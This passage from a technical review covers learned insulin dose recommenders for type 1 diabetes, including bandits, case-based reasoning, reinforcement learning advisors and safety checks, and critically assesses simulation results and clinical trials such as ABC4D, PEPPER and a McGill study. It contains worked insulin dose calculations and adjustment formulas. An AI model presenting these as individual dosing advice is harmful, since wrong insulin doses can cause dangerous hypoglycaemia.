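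For unseen type 1 patients, however, the average forecast error was 12.8 mg/dL in adults, 16.3 in adolescents and 30.0 in children. Unless nearly all of those errors were underestimates, the forecasts were too inaccurate for a margin of 10 to give much assurance. Fitting the network to each patient reduced the errors by only 2% to 4%. The gains in time in range suggest that the shield may still help, but its theorem offers little protection to new patients, especially children. The two-hour forecast would also miss lows that develop later.

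### Bandits that learn for one person

The eight policies had stopped learning before they were tested on new patients, whereas ESCADA and SALE-LTS learn from the person they advise. The drop of 8 to 13 points therefore doesn't estimate what would happen if someone started using a bandit. A bandit avoids much of the problem because it doesn't assume that one patient resembles another. But it has to learn from a few hundred meals instead of decades of simulated treatment, and its early mistakes affect a real person.

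The study is more relevant to a bandit's fixed inputs. Developers may choose the kernel, noise variance and smoothness bound by testing on virtual patients, and those values can be wrong for a real patient, just as a policy can. A similar mismatch arises when a person's insulin needs change, because the model learned from earlier doses, when their body responded differently. Continued learning can correct this only as fast as new results outweigh the old ones.

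A shield could also check a bandit's doses, preferably with a forecast that covers the whole time the insulin is active. It would add the most protection if the forecast relied on different data from the bandit. If both learned from the same miscounted meals and unrecorded snacks, they could easily make the same mistake, and the shield would not block the dose.

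## What other learning methods are used, and how are they kept safe?

Bandits such as ESCADA learn which dose to recommend. Most other learned dose recommenders keep the standard formula and learn its settings, the carbohydrate ratio (CR) and correction factor (CF), which a clinician can read and change. Their safeguards range from a rule that reduces the next dose after an episode of low blood glucose to a statistical test that new settings must pass before anyone uses them.

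### Run-to-run control

Run-to-run control comes from factories that make products in batches, where engineers adjust the machine after each batch based on how it turned out. In insulin dosing, a batch is a meal or a day. Cai and colleagues cite a 2006 version that used fingerstick readings to adjust the size and timing of meal doses each day. A later version by Herrero and colleagues updates CR and CF every day from CGM data. The size of the change depends on the gap between the target and the lowest glucose level after the meal.

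For a meal that starts at the target with no insulin on board, a simple rule of this kind is

new CR = carbohydrate / (dose + (lowest glucose − target) / CF)

Suppose someone with a target of 110 mg/dL takes 6 units for 60 grams of carbohydrate, and their glucose falls to 60. With a CF of 50, the software calculates that the dose was one unit too large and changes CR from 10 to 60/5 = 12.

Using the lowest reading protects against a problem described earlier, in which sugar eaten to treat a low makes the dose look too small. If this person eats glucose tablets at 65 mg/dL and rebounds to 135, the lowest reading is still 65, so the software reduces the dose, though by too little because the tablets stopped the fall early.

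Run-to-run control works well only if one day resembles the next. Vettoretti and colleagues point out that exercise, hormonal cycles, stress, alcohol and illness all make days differ. If blood sugar fell too low after a football match on Tuesday, the method would reduce Wednesday's dose, even though the usual dose would have been fine. They describe the simulated results as promising, but run-to-run control on its own did worse than a version that keeps separate settings for different situations.

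### Case-based reasoning

That version, also by Herrero and colleagues, adds case-based reasoning. The software stores a CR and a CF for each combination of meal (breakfast, lunch or dinner) and exercise (none, moderate or intense), which makes nine cases. At each meal it goes through four steps:

1. Retrieve the stored case most similar to the present meal.
2. Reuse that case's CR and CF in the standard formula.
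3. Revise the settings if CGM data from the next five hours show a poor result.
4. Retain the revised settings for the next similar meal.

The revision follows one of two rules. If the lowest glucose after the meal is at or below a threshold such as 80 mg/dL,

new CR = CR × 80 / lowest glucose

Otherwise,

new CR = CR + K × (target area − actual area)

where the areas are those under the glucose curve and K sets the size of the step. A large area means high glucose, so it lowers CR and raises the next dose.

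The rule for lows takes priority, even if glucose was very high earlier in the same five hours. It also changes CR quickly. In the example above, a low of 60 mg/dL would raise CR from 10 to 13.3 and cut the next dose for 60 grams from 6 units to 4.5. The right dose is 5, so glucose would end 25 mg/dL above target, and the slower rule would then bring CR back down. Lying on the sensor can cause a false reading of 40 mg/dL, which would halve the dose for food.

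After revising CR, the software multiplies it by a constant to get CF. This can spread an error from one setting to the other. Someone who habitually undercounts carbohydrate needs a lower CR to compensate, but their response to a correction dose doesn't change. Lowering CF in proportion would make their correction doses too large.

In a one-month simulation of 20 virtual patients, the combined method controlled glucose significantly better than run-to-run control alone, and it coped with counting errors and sensor noise. But it learns slowly about rare situations. If a person exercises hard before dinner once a week, the software revises its settings for that case only about four times a month. On the first such evening, it has to use settings from the most similar case, which may give too much insulin.

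Vettoretti and colleagues describe two later designs. Torrent-Fontbona and López added the carbohydrate count, starting glucose and planned exercise to each case, and averaged the settings of several similar cases instead of copying one. Their design did better than the original over three simulated months. Brown and colleagues also considered the order of past cases. Their method cut a combined index of high and low glucose risk by up to 27% after three revisions. Trials have since used the original method in an app called ABC4D.

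### A reinforcement-learning advisor from 2020

A neural network can combine many more inputs than a table of cases, but it needs far more data, so developers often train it on simulated patients first. Vettoretti and colleagues describe a network trained this way to adjust the glucose value in the standard formula. On average, it controlled glucose better than the formula alone, but in a "non-negligible number of cases" its dose gave worse control. After training, the network was not adapted to individual patients.

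Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a second stage of training on each patient. They believed theirs was the first personalised bolus advisor to use deep reinforcement learning, which is reinforcement learning with neural networks. Their advisor multiplies each term of the calculator by a learned gain:

dose = g₁ × carbohydrate / CR + g₂ × (glucose − target) / CF − g₃ × IOB

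With all three gains set to 1, this is the standard calculator. One network, the actor, sets the gains from recent CGM readings, the carbohydrate count, the time and the insulin on board. A second network, the critic, estimates the total future reward from those gains. After each meal, the software corrects the critic's estimate using the reward that followed, then shifts the actor towards gains with higher estimated reward.

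The reward adds up a score for every CGM reading until the next meal or for five hours, whichever is shorter. A reading in range scores 0.5, one from 180 to 300 mg/dL scores −0.8, and one from 30 to 70 scores −1.5. The advisor can therefore raise its total with a dose that causes ten minutes of low glucose, if the dose also prevents more than about 15 minutes of moderately high glucose. A reading of 35 scores the same as one of 69. Many clinicians would reject both the trade-off and the equal scoring.

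The safeguards were loose. Each gain had to stay between 0.2 and 2. For someone with a glucose of 160 mg/dL, a target of 110, a meal containing 60 grams of carbohydrate, a CR of 10, a CF of 50 and one unit of insulin on board, the calculator recommends 6 units, and those limits allow any dose from 0 to 13.8 units. During personal training, the gains also had to be above 1 if glucose was high before the meal and below 1 if it was low. This rule has no effect when glucose starts at a normal level. Zhu and colleagues suggested stronger constraints for real patients.

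The advisor first trained on the simulator's average patient, where it could try doses at random, and then for 180 simulated days on each of 10 adults and 10 adolescents. It was compared with a dose calculator over the next 90 days, with insulin sensitivity varying by 30% over the day.

| Group | Method | Time in range | Time below range | LBGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Calculator | 74.1% | 5.5% | 1.5 |
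| Adults | Learned advisor | 80.9% | 1.9% | 0.7 |
| Adolescents | Calculator | 54.9% | 6.5% | 2.4 |
| Adolescents | Learned advisor | 61.6% | 4.3% | 1.3 |

The advisor had about 540 meals to adapt to each patient, while the calculator's settings stayed fixed and left both groups above the 4% limit for time below range. A clinician would probably have reduced some of the calculator's doses within six months. The results cover only the period after training, so they do not include any lows the advisor caused while learning. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that six months of training may be too long for patients and that stopping early could leave the doses worse.

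### Thompson sampling checked by a glucose forecast

Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, apply the safeguard after the learning algorithm has chosen a dose. Their controller, TSODE, runs an insulin pump and can give up to 3 units at a time, in steps of 0.2 units. It assigns each moment to one of 91 states based on the glucose level and how fast it is changing. For each dose in each state, it tracks the mean and variance of the rewards so far.

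Thompson sampling uses these records to propose a dose. The controller draws a plausible average reward for each dose from a bell curve, which is wider if it has tried that dose less often, and proposes the dose with the highest draw. At mealtimes it adds insulin for the carbohydrate. A neural network then forecasts glucose for the next 30 minutes, and the dose passes if

P(W ≥ L and S ≥ −γ) ≥ 1 − α

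Here W is a weighted average of the predicted glucose levels, S is their slope, L and γ are the limits, and α is the accepted risk. To allow for error, the software uses conformal calibration, which adjusts each forecast by how far past forecasts missed. For instance, if 95% of past forecasts were no more than 15 mg/dL too high, it could subtract 15 mg/dL from the new one before checking the limit. If a dose fails, the software searches for the largest dose below it that passes, and gives no insulin if none does. Caps on insulin on board and on late-night doses also apply.

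After 30 days of learning, Liu and colleagues tested the controller for 14 simulated days in virtual adults.

| Controller | Time in range | Time below range | Average glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed meal doses | 15.0% | 0.0% | 211.7 mg/dL |
| PID | 77.6% | 21.8% | 98.5 mg/dL |
| Thompson sampling with a predictive controller | 75.9% | 23.1% | 100.5 mg/dL |
| TSODE | 83.8% | 8.8% | 123.8 mg/dL |

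A PID controller sets insulin from the current glucose error, the error's sum over time and its rate of change. The abstract gives a time in range of 87.9% for TSODE, which is higher than the table's figure, but the conclusion matches the table.

TSODE had much less hypoglycaemia than the two automatic controllers, but glucose was still too low 8.8% of the time. That is more than two hours a day, over twice the recommended limit. The experiment can't show whether TSODE would beat a reasonably set dose calculator, because the fixed meal doses were plainly far too small. They left average glucose above 210 mg/dL, which no such calculator would do.

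Liu and colleagues also trained TSODE on two patients and tested it on a third, whose glucose was in range 88.9% of the time and below range 3.8% of the time. They compare this with 75.1% and 24.8% for PID, but their table lists those figures under one of the training patients. With PID, the third patient's glucose was in range 89.3% of the time and below range 10.0% of the time, so TSODE's only advantage was less hypoglycaemia.

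The 30-minute forecast is short for this purpose. If insulin acts evenly over four hours, only an eighth of its effect appears in that time. Two excess units that would eventually lower glucose by 100 mg/dL would lower it by only about 12 mg/dL within the forecast. The controller also skips the forecast check when glucose is high and rising, as it is after most meals. That is when a controller that doses too readily is most likely to add insulin before the last bolus has taken effect.

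### The Seldonian test

A Seldonian algorithm adopts a change only if data show, with a stated level of confidence, that the change meets a safety condition set in advance. Otherwise, it returns no solution and the old settings remain. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, a tutorial for a software library, applies this method to CR and CF in one virtual adult.

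The method assumes that a physician proposes a carbohydrate ratio (CR) between 5 and 15 and a correction factor (CF) between 15 and 25. Each morning the software draws a pair of settings at random from this range and uses it all day. The algorithm then looks for a smaller range, a square with a third of the original area, that gives better glucose levels. To be safe, the new range must cause no more hypoglycaemia than the old one.

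The software measures hypoglycaemia by penalising each glucose reading below 108 mg/dL. The penalty rises with the fifth power of the distance below 108, from 0.03 at 90 mg/dL to 1.2 at 70 and 6.9 at 54. A day's score is the negative of its average penalty, and the old range scores −5.4.

The algorithm works in four steps:

1. It divides the recorded days into two halves.
2. It uses one half to find the square that appears to give the best glucose levels while meeting the condition.
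3. In the other half, it takes the days whose settings happened to fall inside that square and estimates the square's hypoglycaemia score.
4. It adopts the square only if the score is at least −5.4 with 95% confidence.

A common form of the final test is

average score − t × s / √n ≥ −5.4

where n is the number of days used, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t comes from Student's t distribution. The test needs separate data because the search favours whichever square had the luckiest days. Judged on those same days, the square would look safer than it is.

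In 100 experiments at each of ten amounts of data, the algorithm never returned a range that broke the condition. Without the test, the same search returned ranges that broke it even with as many as 100 days of data. The algorithm began to find solutions with about 15 days of data, but it needed about 1,000 days, or nearly three years, to find one every time.

Much of that drawback arises because few days count toward the test. Half the days go to the search, and only about a third of the rest fall inside the new square. That leaves about 170 days for the test after 1,000 days, but only two or three after 15. Two or three days are too few to justify much confidence in a formula that relies on roughly bell-shaped averages, because a rare severe low may not have happened yet.

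The condition is also weak here because the old range was dangerous. The simulation cut a day short if glucose fell below 36 mg/dL or rose above 350 mg/dL, and gave the remaining hours the lowest possible score, about −29. An average of −5.4 is as bad as spending nearly a fifth of every day at that score. A new range could meet the condition and still be unacceptable to any clinician. Clinicians would want a fixed limit on time spent with low glucose instead.

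The test also doesn't make the data collection safe. At a CR of 5, a 60-gram meal gets 12 units of insulin, and at a CR of 15 it gets 4. In one of the tutorial's two example days, drawn with a CR of 5, glucose fell until the simulation stopped. Safe-set methods such as ESCADA check each dose before the person takes it, whereas this test only determines whether to keep a change after it has been tried. A real trial would have to vary the settings much less, and small differences take longer to detect.

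Repeated testing also increases the risk of adopting an unsafe change. If each test had a 5% error rate, a clinic that tested a slightly unsafe change every month would have up to a 46% chance of adopting at least one within a year. Reducing that risk would require a stricter threshold for each test, and therefore still more data.

### A Gaussian process that respects physiology

Cai and colleagues aimed to give useful advice after only two days of data. Their method does not need CR or CF. It predicts how glucose will change over the next 15 minutes from the last eight CGM readings, the dose and the carbohydrate, then feeds each prediction back in to build a two-hour curve.

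With so little data, an ordinary Gaussian process may conclude that insulin raises glucose, for example because the person took their largest doses with their largest meals. The straight-line insulin effect described earlier prevents this. Its slope, a, has to satisfy

a < −(s² e^(−1/2) / ℓ) × √N × √(α₁² + … + α_N²)

where s and ℓ are the size and length scale of the kernel, N is the number of data points, and the α values are the weights the model gives them. The first factor is the steepest slope that one data point can add. The right-hand side therefore covers the worst case, in which all the points push the wrong way together. A matching condition makes carbohydrate raise glucose.

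In records from hospital patients with type 1 diabetes, nearly all of the constrained model's predictions moved in the right direction, compared with 67.8% for an ordinary Gaussian process. However, the constraint fixes only the direction of insulin's effect, not its size. A model that predicts a drop of 10 mg/dL per unit of insulin satisfies the constraint even if the true drop is 50 mg/dL, and it would recommend far too much insulin.

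Other parts of the method limit that danger. The software picks the dose that minimises

(penalty for predicted glucose) + 20 × (dose − previous dose)²

where the previous dose is the last one for the same kind of meal. The penalty includes the fivefold weight on low readings mentioned earlier, and it rises with the uncertainty of the predictions. A one-unit change costs as much as one early reading 40 mg/dL below target or nearly 90 above. The dose also has to stay within 3 units of the previous one and below 20 units in total, and the software limits it further if earlier insulin is still active.

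The cap on changes applies to the dose itself, which could cause trouble when meals differ in size. Suppose someone who needs one unit per 10 grams of carbohydrate ate 100 grams at yesterday's dinner and took 10 units. If tonight's dinner has 40 grams, they need 4 units, but the cap would not let the dose fall below 7. This problem could not appear in the simulations, because the size of each meal varied by only about 3 or 4 grams from day to day.

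The simulations covered ten virtual adults for four days each. A standard calculator chose the doses for the first two days, and the researchers compared it with the learned method over the next two. Carbohydrate counts were wrong by up to 30% in either direction. The table gives median results.

| Conditions | Calculator, in range | Learned, in range | Calculator, below 70 | Learned, below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
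| Correct basal rate, regular meals | 85.9% | 90.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correct basal rate, one skipped and one extra meal | 86.1% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Basal rate 20% too low | 71.7% | 84.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Basal rate 10% too high | 89.8% | 89.4% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

With regular meals and the correct basal rate, neither method caused any hypoglycaemia, and the learned doses added 4.2 percentage points of time in range, or about an hour a day. The largest gain came when basal insulin was too low and the learned meal doses made up for the shortage, though correcting the basal rate would be better for a patient. When basal insulin was too high, the two methods did about equally well, and the small difference in time below range could be due to chance.

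Cai and colleagues regard the calculator as nearly optimal because it had the simulator's exact CR and CF, but its glucose target was 140 mg/dL. The learned method's target was a curve that peaks at 160 and returns to 140 after two hours, when much of the insulin is still active, so its eventual target was lower. In the last row of the table, 10% more basal insulin raised the calculator's time in range to 89.8%, nearly the learned method's 90.1%, with a little hypoglycaemia. This suggests that a calculator with a lower target might have closed most of the gap. The learned method chose only about 60 doses in each test, and even with no lows in 60 meals, the true rate of lows could be as high as 5%.

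The researchers then ran the method on the records of 40 hospital patients with type 1 diabetes, whose average A1c was 9.3%. Doctors had already chosen the doses, and the method's recommendations were not used to treat anyone. Over 504 meals, the recommended dose differed from the doctor's by 1.24 units on average. It was within 20% of the doctor's dose at 65.1% of meals and identical at 28.0%. For basal insulin, the average difference was 1.46 units, and 83.6% of recommended doses were within 20% of the doctor's.

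Some of this agreement follows from the design. The previous dose in these records was the doctor's own, the method penalises departures from it, and the hospital served meals of similar size each day. Repeating yesterday's dose might have agreed about as often, but Cai and colleagues do not report that comparison. Doctors also differ among themselves, and Tyler and Jacobs cite studies in which software agreed with physicians almost as closely as physicians agreed with one another. Agreement with the doctors makes wildly wrong advice seem unlikely, but it can't show whether the patients' glucose would have been better or worse with the method's doses.

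### PEPPER's safety modules

PEPPER, a research project funded by the European Union, built its safeguards as a separate system around a case-based dose recommender. *A modular safety system for an insulin dose recommender* describes four modules that share a glucose forecast:

- Alerts and alarms warn the person of predicted high or low glucose.
- A pump module stops basal insulin when the forecast shows a low.
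- A carbohydrate recommender advises how much sugar to eat to treat a low.
- A personal limit restricts the dose that the recommender can advise.

According to Zhu and colleagues, the dose limit uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with a range for each uncertain quantity instead of a single value. If a meal may contain 50 to 70 grams and CR may be 10 to 12, the meal needs 4.2 to 7 units, and a cautious limit would be towards the lower end.

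The researchers tested the modules in eight adults on injections, who could not use the module that stops a pump. The doses came from a standard calculator, so the study did not test learning. *A modular safety system for an insulin dose recommender* (2020) reports that between a two-week run-in and the end of the study, median time below 54 mg/dL fell from 0.82% to 0.33%, while time in range rose from 52.8% to 61.3%. The study had no control group, so the improvement could partly reflect the extra attention that comes with being in a study. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* notes that in a later randomised trial, the whole PEPPER system did not significantly raise time in range compared with a standard calculator.

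### What each safeguard prevents and misses

Any of these safeguards could be attached to almost any learning method, including a bandit. They stop different errors.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dose cap | Huge doses from a typing mistake or a failed model | An excess of one or two units |
| Limit on insulin on board | Repeated doses that add up | A single overdose when no earlier insulin is active |
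| Glucose forecast | Lows that the model can foresee within its time span | Later lows, and effects of anything not recorded |
| Small steps | A large change after one misleading result | Steady drift in the wrong direction, and sudden falls in need |
| Human approval | Changes that make no sense for this person | Errors at single meals between reviews |

Dose caps are the simplest safeguard, and they work even if everything else in the software is wrong. But they have to leave room for large meals. The person in the earlier example needs 5 units for 50 grams, and each unit lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL. A 20-unit maximum would allow four times the right dose. Even a cap 20% above the right dose would allow 6 units, which would bring their glucose down to 60 mg/dL. To keep it from falling below 70 mg/dL, the cap would have to be 5.8 units. Setting a cap that tight requires such a precise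 estimate of the right dose that the cap would hardly be needed.

Limits on insulin on board guard against taking a second dose because the first has not worked yet. The limit has to rise at meals, or it would block the insulin needed for the food. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) uses one strategy for fasting and another for the hours after eating. The simulated patients in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* have a cruder rule of at least 60 minutes between boluses, along with daily maximums. If insulin acts evenly over four hours, three-quarters of the first dose is still active after 60 minutes.

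A forecast can catch a combination of causes that no single limit would, such as a normal dose taken while glucose is already falling. But it has to cover the time the insulin acts, and a forecast four or five hours ahead is much less accurate than one 30 minutes ahead.

Making changes in small steps gives more time to notice a mistake. Limiting increases more tightly than decreases is safer than limiting both equally, because insulin needs can drop overnight after exercise or at the end of an illness. Herrero and colleagues' rule for low blood glucose does this, but Cai and colleagues' 3-unit cap does not. The limits should apply to the settings used to calculate the dose, rather than to the dose itself, so that the dose can still vary with the size of the meal.

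Vettoretti and colleagues describe Advisor Pro, a commercial product that sends new settings to patients only after a clinician approves them. The clinician may know things that don't appear in the glucose data, such as that a patient has started a new drug or is trying to become pregnant. Approval suits weekly or monthly changes, but clinicians can't review three doses a day for every patient. A reviewer who has accepted fifty sensible suggestions also may not look closely at the next.

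An ordinary carbohydrate-counting error can get past all five safeguards. If the person above enters 60 grams for a 50-gram meal, they get 6 units and end at 60 mg/dL. The dose is below any practical cap, and no earlier insulin is active. The forecast uses the same wrong count, so it predicts a normal result. The settings have not changed, so a limit on the size of each change has no effect, and a clinician has already approved them.

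The remaining protection is to detect falling glucose and eat carbohydrate. *Design of the health monitoring system for the artificial pancreas* describes an alarm that predicts low glucose 15 minutes ahead. In past records it detected 93.5% of low episodes, with 2.9 false alarms a day, enough that some people would start to ignore it. In simulation it cut time below 70 mg/dL from 15% to 3%. In the first clinical test, the volunteer had taken about 3 units too much insulin before she arrived. The system reduced her insulin and sent four alerts, and she ate carbohydrate. Her glucose still went too low, though the staff could manage it. Someone on injections at home could respond to the alert by eating carbohydrate, but would have no pump to reduce their insulin.

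## What happened when learned recommenders were tried in people?

No published trial appears to have used a safe bandit algorithm to dose insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. ESCADA, SALE-LTS and the interior-point method have been used only on virtual patients. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review published in October 2026, covers three medical databases up to 24 July 2026. It found seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing, none of which tested a bandit algorithm.

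The closest registered trial tests a system trained by reinforcement learning that adds boluses to automated insulin delivery. Tundra Space's registry listing, *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, describes a crossover comparison in 16 adults that began in February 2025. The results do not seem to have been published. The evidence from people therefore comes almost entirely from systems that adjust a calculator's settings, and most of these did no better than the calculator.

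### ABC4D, from pilot to controlled trial

Reddy, Pesl and colleagues tested ABC4D, the phone app that combines case-based reasoning with run-to-run control, first in a clinic and then at home (*Clinical safety and feasibility of the Advanced Bolus Calculator*). Four people spent eight and a half hours in a research clinic and ate two measured meals, and none had low blood glucose. Ten adults on injections then used the app at home for six weeks. They visited the clinic weekly so that the team could upload their glucose data and approve or decline each change to a carbohydrate ratio (CR). No single change could exceed 20%.

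The median number of lows after meals fell from 4.5 in the first week to 2.0 in the last (p = 0.1). The number of times participants needed carbohydrate to treat a low also fell, from 1.8 to 0.7 (p = 0.06). With ten people, either change could be due to chance, and the last week covered fewer meals (150, down from 182). The study had no control group, and the team reviewed everyone's settings before it began. A rise in lows in the fifth week came mainly from one participant who took extra correction doses.

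Reddy and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether the app works, but Vettoretti and colleagues wrote in their 2020 review that the pilot demonstrated the app's effectiveness and that ABC4D had reduced lows after meals.

*Safety and efficacy of an adaptive bolus calculator for Type 1 diabetes* (2023) describes a later controlled trial in which 37 adults on injections, with a median A1c of 7.7%, used ABC4D and a standard calculator for 12 weeks each. They used the two in random order, with a six-week gap between them. In this crossover design, each person serves as their own comparison, so differences between people matter less.

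Among the 33 participants analysed, daytime time in range rose by a median of 0.1 percentage points with ABC4D and 1.9 with the calculator (p = 0.53). The difference favours the calculator by about 15 minutes between 7 am and 10 pm.

Individual results varied a good deal, with the middle half of participants changing by −2.6 to +4.0 points with ABC4D and by −3.8 to +10.1 with the calculator. If those changes follow a bell curve and the two periods are independent, the true effect of ABC4D lies roughly between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 2. This range is approximate because the published figures are medians, but it makes a large benefit unlikely.

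The researchers concluded that ABC4D was safe and gave "the same level of glycaemic control" as the calculator. The claim of equal control is too strong. The trial's registration, Imperial College London's *Clinical assessment of a novel advanced bolus calculator for type 1 diabetes*, gives the hypothesis that ABC4D is no worse than a standard calculator. Supporting that requires a confidence interval that excludes any loss of control larger than a margin chosen in advance, and a high p-value alone does not provide one. The abstract also gives no hypoglycaemia figures to support the safety claim, and unchanged time in range can't replace them.

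Participants accepted 78.7% of the meal doses ABC4D recommended and 93.5% of those the standard calculator recommended (p = 0.009). A quarter of participants accepted 56% or less of ABC4D's recommendations. They also reduced the recommended doses by more when using ABC4D.

The standard calculator's acceptance rate is typical. In Pinsker and colleagues' study of the trend-based pump calculator, users followed the standard calculator exactly for 89% of boluses and the new one for 91%. People were therefore willing to accept a different formula, at least in that small study, so something about ABC4D's advice made its users more cautious.

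An earlier randomised comparison had 25 participants in parallel groups, with A1c after six months as the main outcome, according to a registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2014). The study finished in 2021, but the only publication linked to the record is the six-week pilot.

### PEPPER

PEPPER pairs a case-based recommender with the safety modules described earlier. In *Safety and feasibility of the PEPPER adaptive bolus advisor and safety system*, Avari, Leal and colleagues compared it with a standard calculator in London and Girona. Fifty-four adults, 28 on pumps and 26 on injections, completed a four-week run-in with the standard calculator. Staff reviewed their basal dose, CR and correction factor (CF) at enrolment. All of them could count carbohydrate and had normal awareness of hypoglycaemia, and their median A1c was 7.7%. They were then meant to use PEPPER and the calculator for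 12 weeks each, in random order.

Median time in range was 55.0% during the run-in, 58.4% with the calculator and 62.5% with PEPPER. The difference of about four points between PEPPER and the calculator equals about an hour a day, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.27). Time below 70 mg/dL was 2.2% with PEPPER and 2.3% with the calculator, and time below 54 mg/dL was 0.4% with both. A1c was also the same with both, at 7.5%.

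The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Avari and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of 10.7 points, more than twice what they observed. Ten pump users then had to stop because the pump's manufacturer left the market, and only 34 people completed both periods. The main analysis also treated the two periods as if they came from different people, which wastes much of the advantage of a crossover. The researchers also compared each person with themselves, using the 33 people who completed both periods and used the recommender. Their time in range rose by a median of 4.2 points with PEPPER and 1.2 points with the calculator (p = 0.10).

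Even a clear difference would not have shown that learning helped, because the safety modules were also active only in the PEPPER period, and any of them could have improved glucose control.

The hypoglycaemia results are mildly encouraging. A quarter of participants spent more than 6.4% of their time below 70 mg/dL with the calculator, whereas with PEPPER a quarter spent more than 3.3%. The only severe episode happened at night during the calculator period. But participants thought they had lows more often with PEPPER (p = 0.03), although the sensors recorded no increase. Avari and colleagues suspect that the extra alerts, which warned of lows before they happened, gave participants this impression. People who think they are having more lows may well reduce their doses.

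The recommender had little data to learn from. People asked for advice about four times a day, but the reviewing clinicians approved a median of 46% of these cases for learning. They rejected meals of less than 20 grams, meals followed by more food or insulin within five hours, meals taken with more than four units of insulin on board, and cases with poor sensor data. That left about 155 usable meals per person in 12 weeks. The software sorted them by time of day, exercise, alcohol, stress, fever, menstrual cycle and several other circumstances, so it probably had only a few examples of many situations.

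Participants accepted 87% of the doses PEPPER recommended. When they rejected one, the dose they took instead typically differed by 1.5 units. For someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, that difference would change glucose by 75 mg/dL.

### The Montreal trial

One randomised trial, run by a team at McGill University in Montreal, found a benefit in its main outcome (*A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*). Every week the software fitted a model of the person's glucose to the previous seven days of data and estimated which settings would have worked best. It then moved the current settings towards those estimates, and moved them further when the model fitted the data well. The control group used the same app without the updates.

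The 84 participants were on injections and had an A1c of at least 7.5%. About 40% took fixed meal doses instead of counting carbohydrate. Average A1c started at 8.6% in both groups and fell over 12 weeks to 8.1% with the updates and 8.5% without them. After adjustment for starting A1c, the difference was 0.40 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.75). A1c rose by at least half a percentage point in 21% of the control group and 2% of the group with updates, so part of the benefit came from preventing deterioration.

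In the sensor data, however, time in range, time below range and glucose variability did not differ between the groups. An A1c difference of 0.4 points usually corresponds to about 11 mg/dL of average glucose, which a sensor should detect. The researchers suggest that the trial was too small to detect it and that the first-generation sensors were inaccurate. The sensor averages also covered all 12 weeks, including the early ones, when the settings had barely changed, whereas A1c depends most on the last month or so. These explanations are plausible, but the confidence interval for the A1c difference comes close to zero, and a second trial would make the result much more convincing.

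Neither group had a severe low. Both spent more than the recommended maximum of 4% of their time below 70 mg/dL, though the sensors may have overestimated this. The study sensor gave more low readings than a newer type that some participants also wore. The group receiving updates had more adverse events (22, compared with 4), but over half of these were respiratory infections.

Meal settings changed by more than 20% in 45% of the algorithm's users and 7% of the control group. Basal doses changed that much in 36% and 5%, respectively. Among the algorithm's users, 29% ended with more basal and more mealtime insulin, 26% with less of both, and the rest with more of one and less of the other. These opposing changes may be why total insulin did not differ between the groups.

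Participants overrode 41 of the 504 weekly recommendations, or 8%. A clinician had to approve any setting that had changed by more than 30%, and approved all 50 without modification. In interviews with 12 users, ten expressed strong trust in the algorithm and half said they liked its gradual changes.

### Advisors from Virginia, Oregon and Israel

Other groups have tested broader advisors that combine dose advice with periodic changes to the settings. At the University of Virginia, 24 people spent two 48-hour visits under observation, one with their usual care and one with the university's advisor. Avari and colleagues report that the advisor significantly reduced both hypoglycaemia and glucose variability. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, describes a longer trial at home by Bisio and colleagues, who tested a similar system for three months in 80 adolescents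 and adults on injections. Neither time in range nor A1c differed significantly between the advisor and control groups.

Research on case-based advice goes back further, but the early studies provide little information about patients' glucose. Tyler and Jacobs describe a 2008 study that followed 20 adults for six weeks to build a library of cases for physicians, but they found no published glucose outcomes for the participants.

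Tyler's group in Oregon later built a system that finds the most similar past situations (k-nearest neighbours) and tested it in 16 people for four weeks. According to Avari and colleagues, hypoglycaemia fell overnight, but so did time in range (p = 0.034), and daytime hypoglycaemia did not decrease. The group then put the system into an app, DailyDose, which 25 adults used for eight weeks. *Assessment of a Decision Support System for Adults with Type 1 Diabetes* reports no significant improvement in glucose control, although time in range was higher when people accepted the advice.

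That association is hard to interpret. The advice may have helped those who followed it, but people may also be more willing to accept advice in weeks when their glucose is easier to control. Illness, restaurant meals and unplanned exercise all make control harder and give people good reason to ignore the app.

Advisor Pro, the clinician-approved product mentioned earlier, comes from the Israeli company DreaMed. An early feasibility study with 13 participants found no difference in time in range or hypoglycaemia. In the larger trial, either the software or physicians adjusted the settings of 122 pump users for six months. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* reports that time in range with the software was not inferior to that with intensive adjustment by physicians. This is useful evidence that software can take over some of a clinician's work, but it doesn't show that a learned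 dose is better than one from a well-kept calculator, because physicians kept the comparison group's settings up to date.

In *Decision Support Tool for Self-Management of Insulin Dosing in Type 1 Diabetes*, Nimri, Weizman Demri and colleagues have since tried sending algorithm-generated advice directly to people who inject insulin. Their proof-of-concept study had no comparison group, so it can help show whether this is feasible but not whether the advice is better than a calculator's.

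### Weekly learning inside an automated pump

Pinsker, Dassau and colleagues (2022) tested an automated pump system whose settings changed every week without supervision, in *Outpatient Randomized Crossover Comparison of Zone Model Predictive Control Automated Insulin Delivery*. Thirty-five adults used it for 13 weeks and an ordinary pump with a sensor for another 13, in random order. Time in range was 69% with the automated system and 66% with the ordinary pump (p = 0.22). Median time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% with the automated system and 3.0% with the ordinary pump (p = 0.002).

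The reduction in lows can't be credited to learning, because one period had both automated delivery and weekly changes to the settings, while the other had neither. Automated delivery reduces lows on its own. Pinsker and colleagues suggest that it was responsible here, since time below range changed little as the weekly adjustments accumulated (a median of 1.2% in the first week of adjustment and 1.0% in the last).

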